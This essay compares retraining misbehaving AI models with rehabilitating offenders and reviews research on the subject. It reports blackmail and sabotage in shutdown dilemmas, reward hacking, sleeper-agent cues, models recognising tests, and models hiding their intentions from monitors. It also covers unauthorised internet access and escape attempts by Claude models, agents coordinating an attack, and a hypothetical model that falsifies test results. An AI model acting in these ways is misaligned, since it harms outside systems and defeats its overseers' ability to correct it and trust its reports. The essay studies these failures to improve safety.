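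Without the last step, the model would probably have learned the same tricks again. Restoring a checkpoint is more thorough than fine-tuning in one respect, because the restored parameters are unaffected by the discarded days of training. But it does not remove faults acquired before the checkpoint, and Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview still took some reckless actions to complete its tasks. The company reported no comparison with a fine-tuned copy, so this case does not show which method works better.

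Going back also requires little rework only if someone notices the problem early. Anthropic found out only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was prone to reward hacking, by which point going back would have meant discarding far more work. By spring 2026 the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewarding cheating or being broken.

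To test how much damage bad tasks can do, Anthropic also trained a large Claude model on 80 real sets of tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to attack outside systems and tamper with its own reward. It carried out one particular simulated attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. The model had behaved much better before this training, which is good evidence that rewarding it for cheating caused the change.

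### Teaching refusals and teaching reasons

Fine-tuning is easier to study because researchers can repeat it many times with different data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of data improve a model's conduct in situations the data do not cover.

Kutasov and colleagues started from a problem that Anthropic had reported in 2025. In fictional dilemmas, AI models from several developers sometimes did something seriously wrong to protect themselves or their goals. In one dilemma, a model that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Kutasov and colleagues used three such tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

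Training the model on similar dilemmas, the obvious remedy, reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate the dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts for training, all of them ones in which the model resisted the temptation.

The researchers then generated new replies with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instruction before training. In these transcripts the model again did nothing wrong, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the temptation. After this training, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

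In the most efficient data, the user rather than the model faces temptation. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the model for advice. The model helps the user think through the dilemma. The table gives the size of each dataset in tokens, which are fragments of text that average a little less than a word.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
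|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The retraining worked well only when the advice was good. Claude wrote each reply and then revised it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so ordinary advice barely helped. The rate was only 2% when they skipped a similar revision of the users' questions.

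The results were similar when every set contained 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the advantage of ethical reasoning. But the experiment does not show that the model came to hold the values it expressed. The reasoning in the training data was part of the visible reply, and a model that has learned to write out the case against blackmail may behave better because it writes out that case. That would be good enough for most purposes if the model did so in every situation, but only tests in other situations can establish whether it does.

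Training on dilemmas that resembled the three original tests improved scores on those tests but did not reduce misbehaviour on Anthropic's held-out measures, which were unlike anything used in training. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on a broader assessment, despite using the least training data.

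If a developer trains a model on something close to the test, the model may pass while most of the fault remains. A prison course that teaches people what assessors want to hear has the same effect.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the original misbehaviour came from a gap in safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model used no software tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

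They therefore tried changing the model's default behavior. Before the conversational training, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, most of which were unrelated to blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so they had not fully adopted the character that the documents described.

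Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only a few kinds of wrongdoing and that a score of zero does not guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Most of their experiments used small and mid-sized models. The researchers do not fully understand why the methods work, and do not expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. Anthropic's newer models also had other improvements to their training, so these methods do not account for all of those models' better conduct.

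### How earlier lessons change what examples teach

A set of good examples can fit several principles, and a model may learn the wrong one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents explained a liking for cream cheese over Brie as a preference for affordable things, and the other's explained it as a preference for American things. Both copies then received identical examples of the cheese preferences.

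The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the examples alone, because both copies were given the same ones.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to dilemmas in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. The documents explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The examples that followed were simple conversations. The table shows how often two open models misbehaved:

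| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents' advantage may not last as developers add more data. When trained on up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. At that level the test was too easy to show which method was better, so a harder one might still show a difference.

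Li and colleagues compared a bare set of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting the rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such twisting was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations.

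### Misbehaviour that remains behind a cue

Retraining can also correct a system's behaviour in most situations but fail in a few. In an early demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when given a cue, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the misbehaviour.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that something similar can happen when nobody plants a cue. Conditional misalignment is misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data that produced it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. Models trained this way also start to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

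The researchers then tried to correct the models by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They tested the models with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, asking each one 100 times. After training on all 10,000 examples, the models gave almost no bad answers. But when the models were told to format each answer like computer code, 0.41% of answers were bad, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

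The 0.41% rate is very small. Dubiński and colleagues tested three separately trained models, so it amounts to about 10 bad answers out of 2,400 with the cue, compared with about one without it. Two of the eight questions produced most of the bad answers. The remaining misbehavior is probably real, because the original GPT-4o gave no bad answers even with the cue, and the researchers found the same pattern with a different set of good examples. This suggests that the correction was incomplete, but it is weaker evidence that the corrected model was dangerous.

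Mixing good and bad examples from the start left much more misbehaviour than training on good examples afterwards. When 20% of the mixture was flawed code, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions but 22.3% of the time with the cue. Mixing is closer, though, to what happens when a few bad examples slip into a large training set unnoticed.

The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who did not know about the fish recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

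Dubiński and colleagues also examined inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for or permits the bad behaviour so that the model learns to treat it as following instructions. Anthropic has used this method in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for them. Repeating that instruction at test time produced bad answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, related instructions that did not ask for wrong answers did not have this effect. The method reduces the range of conditions under which a model misbehaves, but some remain.

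MacDiarmid, Wright and their colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways of cheating and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and this led to worse conduct, including attempted sabotage and pretending to share its developer's aims. The researchers then gave it ordinary safety training, which rewards conversational replies that people prefer. Afterwards, the model behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with software tools.

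This fits Kutasov and colleagues' view that conversational training had left a gap, but their own advice data was also conversational and still improved behavior in agentic tests. The quality of the reasoning in that data may explain the difference. MacDiarmid and Wright's model had also been rewarded for cheating, so it had more to unlearn. Varying the form of the training is an easy precaution. Behavior in agentic tests improved faster when Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to ordinary conversations, even though the model did not need the tools.

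### Models that recognise tests

All these results depend on tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how this complicated a joint project with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. The researchers used covert actions as a measurable proxy, counting cases where a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the project, one of the researchers says the scenarios were fairly short, perhaps five to ten steps.

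OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 settings that other members of the project had built separately from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

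But after the training, the models also remarked more often that they were being tested. To see whether this mattered, the researchers edited the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts. Removing remarks about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such remarks made them less common. So some of the improvement may come from the models getting better at spotting tests, and this part would disappear in ordinary use.

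Better recognition of tests probably does not account for the whole improvement. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and training only improved its recognition. The share of tests it failed to recognise would then have to fall by 97% for covert actions to fall from 13% to 0.4%. A smaller change in recognition could still explain a good part of the result.

The improvement was smaller on a second test, which used conversations chosen to resemble real use of ChatGPT. Deception there fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. This test covers simpler kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the second is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

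Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes models that may correctly identify a safety test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Another OpenAI post calls the general pattern reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and behaves accordingly. Training versions of several leading models have done this without special prompting. Good conduct that comes from reward-seeking depends on the model's guess about the grader, so it could change if the guess changes.

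### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its public models. Anthropic eventually found four such incidents and considered one involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. Throughout that incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its chain of thought that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

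Anthropic at first took these statements as a sign of what the model believed, and later said it should not have. When staff showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had described about 1% of it that way.

Anthropic also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. A plain statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

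The model's explanations were persuasive enough to mislead one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when staff removed that reasoning.

Anthropic built simulations of the incidents to test whether later models would do the same. In one, the model could not complete its task within the rules, and Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another, Anthropic measured how often a model tried to escape its test environment without permission. The models are listed roughly from older to newer.

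| Model | Severe harm | Tried to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on the first measure, but no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 was an exception, so the fall from 82% to about 30% does not show steady progress. Improvement from one generation to the next was clearer on the second measure. The models would probably misbehave less often in ordinary use than either set of figures suggests, because an automated tester was trying to provoke them.

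Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that the setting was simulated. In 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 instead treated the computer systems as real but dismissed the people it dealt with as bots or actors. The newer models were right that their settings were simulated, and they might have stopped if they had faced a real target. But Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated, so a developer cannot rely on a model's harmful conduct staying inside simulations.

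Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it identified a likely mistake. It had trained two versions of the model, one with tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for giving up honestly, and one without. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and staff found the version trained without them much more usable, so that version became Mythos 5. The company now thinks leaving the tasks out probably made the model's behaviour worse.

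A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and trained an alternative version from it on a wider range of such tasks. It then scored each version from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) on how far it bent the evidence or the rules to justify its actions. The checkpoint averaged 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the alternative version averaged 2.8. This is the closest thing to a direct test of going back and training differently, and it suggests that doing so helps. However, the experiment used only 12 simulated scenarios and does not show how the alternative version would have behaved on the real internet.

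The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July 2026, while testing Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model. Its first report, quoted in Willison (2026), found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test runs and no known harm. The institute called some of the behaviour "novel and potentially deceptive", according to Dunton (2026) in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

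### When a model takes its own training into account

Fine-tuning would be harder to trust if a model behaved well during training to avoid being changed. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports signs of the reasoning this would require. In Apollo Research's standard tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later versions of itself. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. The tests did not mention training, and nobody had tried to prompt such reasoning.

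In these examples, the model seemed to protect goals it thought its developer wanted. That is harmless, or even useful, as long as the model is right about those goals. A model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well until training ended and keep its goals. Højmark and Newman did not find GLM-5.3 doing this.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning. If so, it may become more common as this kind of training increases. They want developers to search for it throughout training and disclose it if they find it, because a model that had learned to protect its goals this way could look well behaved by the time anyone tested the finished version.

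## Whether rehabilitation is a useful model for retraining AI

It is tempting to treat the research on offenders as a guide to how developers should retrain misbehaving AI models and how far they should trust the result. That inference needs five premises:

1. The misbehaviour came from a lasting disposition, not just from the situation.
2. Training can change that disposition afterwards.
3. The change carries over to new situations.
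4. Assessors can tell that it has happened.
5. People and AI models are alike enough for evidence about one to inform the other.

Experiments on models can test the first four. The fifth is what would make the research on offenders relevant.

### Whether there is a disposition to change

The best evidence that AI models have lasting dispositions is that different models behave differently in the same situation. In Anthropic's simulation of its hacking incidents, for example, Claude Mythos 5 caused severe harm far more often than Claude Sonnet 5.

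The UK AI Security Institute's tests are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) report in *Deviant Machines* that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 35 runs. All 19 occurred in ten runs, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in at least 8 runs and Sol in at most 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

The main objection is that the same model can behave very differently in different situations. Lemieux and Abouzeid, of Georgetown University, coded 18 incidents from 2026 and applied 11 families of criminological theory to them. In the main incidents, the model had a goal, could not achieve it by permitted means, and had access to a forbidden one, such as a leaked password. They also cite a hundredfold reduction when agents ran inside the software a developer uses for its public products.

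Even agents in the same situation can behave differently. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents under test at OpenAI used a software repository as a message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An internal research model drove most of the attack. But some agents read the board and refused to join, calling what they saw "clearly unethical".

A disposition has to mean a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation, and models do seem to have dispositions in this sense. But a developer who retrains a model and then gives it the same impossible tasks, with the same passwords accessible, has left its situation unchanged, as a prison does when it sends a man on a course and then returns him to the same debts and friends.

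### Whether training changes the disposition, and how widely

Developers have better evidence than prisons that they can change a disposition. Kutasov and colleagues almost eliminated misbehaviour on their three tests, a far larger effect than any large trial of a prison programme has found. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) compared an original model with several fine-tuned versions on identical conversation histories, so that only the training differed. No prison could make this comparison. After one kind of training, misbehaviour was 16.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 12.5 to 20.4).

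However, training to correct a fault may also change other behaviour. In the same experiments, the original model misbehaved more after a history of rejection. Only two of the training methods reduced this extra misbehaviour, and both also damaged the model's error correction. A developer that measured only misbehaviour might well have chosen one of them.

Retraining can also change a model's behaviour less broadly than tests suggest. Training on Kutasov and colleagues' advice data improved behaviour on tests unlike anything in the training, which is good evidence that a correction can extend to new situations. But in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, some misbehaviour still appeared in response to cues that an ordinary tester would not think to try.

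The effects of retraining may also fail to carry over from one language to another. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) simulated conversations among groups of ten AI agents and varied how many were instructed to behave ethically. Increasing their number reduced group dysfunction by 1.84 standard deviations in English but increased it by 0.77 in Japanese. A later experiment found the English benefit in all three models tested and suggested that the Japanese result was specific to one model. These results are a reason to test retrained models in several languages, but they aren't evidence that retraining fails to carry over between them, because Fukui changed only the agents' instructions, not their parameters.

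Correcting a model in conversation does not carry over to new conversations. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), researchers challenged six models about answers they considered harmful, and every model acknowledged the harm every time. When the researchers put the original questions to the four most permissive models in new conversations, on the same day and a week later, the answers were about as bad as before. Talking to a model does not alter its parameters, so a chatbot's apology is no evidence that it will behave differently in a later conversation.

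### Whether assessors can tell

People who assess AI models have tools that parole boards lack. OpenAI's researchers edited what a model had written about being tested and found that its behavior changed, which nobody could do with a prisoner's thoughts. The researchers could also repeat a situation as often as they liked.

However, pressure to look good can make the evidence unreliable. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which penalising a model for "bad thoughts" in its written reasoning taught it to hide its intentions while it continued to misbehave. They compare this with restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping, as when a drug dealer learns to spot undercover officers. They do not claim that the two have the same cause, but in both cases assessors should not penalise what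 they rely on as evidence.

Fukui, a psychiatrist who has treated sex offenders for more than twenty years, reports that some men learn to name their distorted thoughts, write convincing essays about their victims and score better on risk assessments without changing what they do. Fukui's *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) looks for the same pattern in four AI models. GPT-4o mini repeated the vocabulary of its ethical instructions more than the others did, but showed little sign of deliberating about the dilemmas. The study likens Llama 3.3, which gave much the same answer whatever the dilemma, to a "model prisoner".

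The study also calls such formal compliance a possible warning sign. That is too strong, even for people, because the Ontario finding that good behaviour in treatment predicted worse offending did not hold up. The evidence on models is also thin, because the study measured deliberation by counting keywords. Fluent compliance probably shows little either way, especially once training has taught the model how to pass.

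### How far models resemble offenders

The case for comparing offenders with AI systems is that a theory can describe conduct without describing minds. Gian Maria Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that criminologists can study AI agents by looking at how they interact, act independently and adapt. Agents might, for example, learn bad conduct from one another, as people do according to social learning theory. Some of the agents on OpenAI's message board did pass hacking methods to each other.

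The argument against using rehabilitation as a model is that similar conduct can have different causes. In a companion paper, also called *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), Fukui reports that agents under heavy ethical constraints often produced compliant statements alongside expressions of distress. Fukui likens this to offenders whose insight never affects their actions, but accepts that an offender has desires that conflict with the rules, while a model has no motives in the human sense. Fukui also suggests that the results have implications for treatment programmes, because monitoring may itself produce the gap between words and conduct. This idea comes from simulations, and only a study of people could support it.

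Direct comparisons of this kind are rare. Fukui studied instructions, while Lemieux and Abouzeid studied incidents. No one seems to have tested a theory of desistance on a model that a developer retrained after it misbehaved.

On present evidence, offender rehabilitation is similar enough to AI retraining to suggest hypotheses but not to predict results. For instance, the modest results of prison programmes are not evidence of how much retraining will improve a model.

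The differences matter at least as much as the likeness, and most of them cut both ways:

| Difference | How it helps the developer | How it makes things harder |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can edit a model | They can try many corrections without its cooperation | An edit can damage something that nobody checks |
| They can copy and restore it | An untreated copy makes an excellent comparison group, and they can undo a failed correction | An old copy may already contain the fault |
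| They can rerun a situation thousands of times | They can measure rare misbehaviour | They can do so only in situations they think of |
| They can inspect its reasoning and internal activity | This can reveal things that an interview would not | Written reasoning can be misleading |
| A model does not age out of misconduct | Maturity cannot explain an improvement | A fault does not fade with time |
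| It has no marriage or job to lose | Its conduct will not collapse after a divorce | Developers cannot rely on such ties to restrain it |
| It may run as many copies | One correction can reach them all | So can one fault |
| Its trainer usually writes its tests | The trainer knows the fault well | The tests may resemble the training |
| It may be unable to consent or take part | Developers need not wait until it is willing | It may make no effort of its own to keep the change going |

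Retraining an AI model has to meet a higher standard than rehabilitating a person, because many copies of the model can run at once. A released prisoner with a one in 10,000 chance of offending on any given day would offend about once in 27 years, and most people would call him reformed. If retraining reduced a fault to one in 10,000 requests, a model handling a million requests a day would still misbehave about 100 times a day.

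People tend to offend less as they get older, which can make a useless prison course look successful. AI models do not age, so a developer cannot count on a model improving without retraining. But this also makes the effect of retraining much easier to measure by comparing the model before and after, provided the developer uses the same tests both times and the model has not learned to recognise them.

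Giving a model something to lose could be dangerous. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so fines and prison would not obviously deter them. Designers could try to make agents value these things, but an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

Consent is the most disputed difference between rehabilitation and retraining. Campedelli describes the dominant view as being that agency requires beliefs and desires, so AI models have no agency and cannot agree to change. He prefers the rival view that agency is a matter of degree and depends on observable conduct. Even if he is right, a model's statement that it welcomes retraining would be weak evidence of consent, because earlier training shaped the statement. Jean Hampton would probably see most retraining as closer to the electric fence than to moral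 education. Training a model on ethical reasons looks more like education, but the developer still chooses the reasons and adjusts the parameters until the model produces them.

### Punishing a machine or reprogramming it

Legal writers have mostly asked whether a machine can be guilty, rather than whether it can be reformed. In 2015 Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 worth of bitcoin a week in an online market. It had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned the project to its creators.

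The law professor Gabriel Hallevy is the best-known defender of criminal liability for AI. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), he proposes three models: a person may commit a crime by using an AI system as an instrument, a person may be liable because the crime was a natural and probable consequence of his conduct, or the system itself may be liable. In *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), he calls the liability of machines an "odd consequence" of existing law, but says it is inevitable unless legislators change the law's basic definitions.

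According to Hot Air's *When robots break the law* (2015), Hallevy thinks two aims of punishment, rehabilitation and incapacitation, can apply to AI. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) add that he treats deletion as the counterpart of the death penalty, and work for the public good as the counterpart of community service. Critics have called these proposals poorly thought out. The public may agree more with Hallevy about rehabilitation. Ungless and colleagues describe research by Gabriel Lima and colleagues in which people wanted to punish AI systems that had caused harm, but expected punishment to work only as rehabilitation, not as retribution or deterrence.

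Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider cases in which an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no human is criminally to blame. They think punishing the system could do some good. Destroying a valuable program would give developers and owners a reason to be careful, and a conviction might give victims some satisfaction. But they conclude that the drawbacks are too great, and that modest changes to the criminal law for people, along with wider civil liability, would work better.

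Their case for punishment depends very little on reforming the machine. They list reprogramming as a possible sanction, but say in a footnote that designing a system to respond to convictions may work less well than designing it to obey the law. A developer can also retrain a model without a conviction. Whether the law should call retraining a punishment is therefore a separate question from whether retraining works.

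In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley argues for skipping punishment altogether with machines. He considers social punishment a clumsy way of getting people to behave better. Engineers can constantly watch a machine, rewire it or replace it, all of which would be "deeply evil" to do to people. He is right that this gives developers far more power than any prison has. But a reader commented on the post that if engineers could point to the line of a program that caused an accident, they could also be confident in the repair. They cannot point to a line in a system that learned its behaviour from data, and although they can easily change the system, it is much harder to know exactly what has changed.

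### Borrowing a theory or borrowing a method

A developer could draw on research on offenders for a theory of why people change or for a way to find out whether they have.

Theories of crime apply poorly to AI models. Criminologist Travis Hirschi held that attachment to others, commitment to a conventional life, involvement in its activities and belief in its rules all restrain people from crime. Lemieux and Abouzeid find that only belief has any counterpart in an AI model. Hirschi and Gottfredson treat low self-control as the root of crime, but this theory also fits poorly. Low self-control predicts impulsive acts, whereas in Anthropic's four hacking incidents the models kept going for between 10 and 34 hours. A programme that teaches teenage boys to pause before they react would not obviously help retrain such a model.

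Experiments on models have shown that training a model on documents about its character can improve its conduct, which gives developers reason enough to use the method. It resembles the identity change described in research on ex-prisoners, but that research adds little to the case for it, since it has not shown that a new identity is what stops people offending.

The theories that fit best are about opportunity and supervision, which implies changing the model's surroundings. Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest better isolation of test systems, monitoring that does not feed into the model's reward, and an approved way out of tasks the model cannot complete. These measures are sensible, and Anthropic's experience with impossible tasks supports the last one, but they are closer to crime prevention than to rehabilitation.

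Methods of evaluation are much safer to borrow, because they do not depend on any likeness between models and offenders. They guard against the mistakes of human evaluators, who can fool themselves when they hope a programme works, whether it treats teenagers or trains software. Developers could have learned most of the same lessons from medicine, but research on offenders is especially relevant because its subjects often have a reason to look reformed, and the institutions that assess them often have an interest in favourable results.

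The methods from rehabilitation research that matter most for retraining AI are comparison groups, independent evaluators, long follow-up and tests that differ from the treatment. Only follow-up needs adapting. A model with fixed parameters will not relapse just because a year has passed, but its users will give it new kinds of work and its developer may train it further. Follow-up should therefore cover new uses and later training as well as elapsed time.

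### A coding model that falsifies test results

Suppose a company's AI model writes software, runs tests on it and reports the results. An engineer compares the reports with the computer's logs and finds that the model falsely reports a pass in 30% of the jobs where it cannot find a permitted way to make the tests pass.

A developer that borrowed theories of desistance might try three things:

- Following identity theory, it could train the model on stories about an AI engineer that admits failure, along with reasons why false reports do harm. This is worth trying, but mainly because similar training has worked in other models.
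- Following the theory of social bonds, it could give the model a reputation score to protect. This could easily backfire, since a model that learns to protect its score has another reason to hide failed tests.
- Following theories of opportunity, it could reward the model for saying that it could not make the tests pass, and run the tests on a system that the model cannot alter.

A developer that borrowed methods of evaluation would not need to decide in advance which of these theories was right. It could proceed like this:

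1. Keep the original model and measure how often it falsifies results in several thousand repeated jobs.
2. Make copies and retrain them in different ways. Give one group of copies the same amount of extra training on ordinary code, to check whether any further training would have helped.
3. Repeat each kind of retraining several times. One retrained copy is a bit like one treated prisoner, because chance affects how each training run turns out.
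4. Have people who did not design the retraining write the final tests, and keep those tests away from the team that did.
5. Score the model on the logs, not on what it says about its honesty.
6. Include work unlike the training, such as reporting laboratory results, and repeat some jobs in other languages and without signs that anyone is checking.

The results might look like this. All the figures are invented, and show how often each version falsely reported success.

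| Version | Coding jobs like those in the training | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 20% |
| Extra training on ordinary code | 27% | 19% |
| Examples of honest reports | 1% | 16% |
| Honest reports with reasons | 2% | 4% |
| Earlier checkpoint, retrained with corrected rewards | 3% | 3% |

A team that tested only coding jobs would choose the version trained on examples of honest reports and announce that it had reduced the fault from 30% to 1%. The laboratory reports show that this version has mostly learned to be honest about code. Either of the last two versions would be a better choice, but the developer would need more runs to choose between them and a check that neither had become worse at writing software.

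The developer would also have to decide what rate of false reports is acceptable. If a version completed 3,000 jobs without a false report, the developer could be about 95% confident that the true rate in jobs of that kind was below 0.1%. At 5,000 such jobs a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean five false reports a day.

Testing would have to continue after release. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' tendency to disclose their own failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, so a later round of training meant to make the model faster could undo the correction. The developer should repeat the full set of tests after every such round. Between rounds, it should compare a random sample of real reports with the logs.

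The company should also keep the automatic log check in place however well the model does. The check takes little effort to run, and it catches a falsely reported pass whether or not the model has changed. It would not catch a false statement about something that leaves no log, such as why the model chose one design over another. For statements like these, the company has to rely on the model's honesty, so it most needs to know whether the retraining carried over to them.
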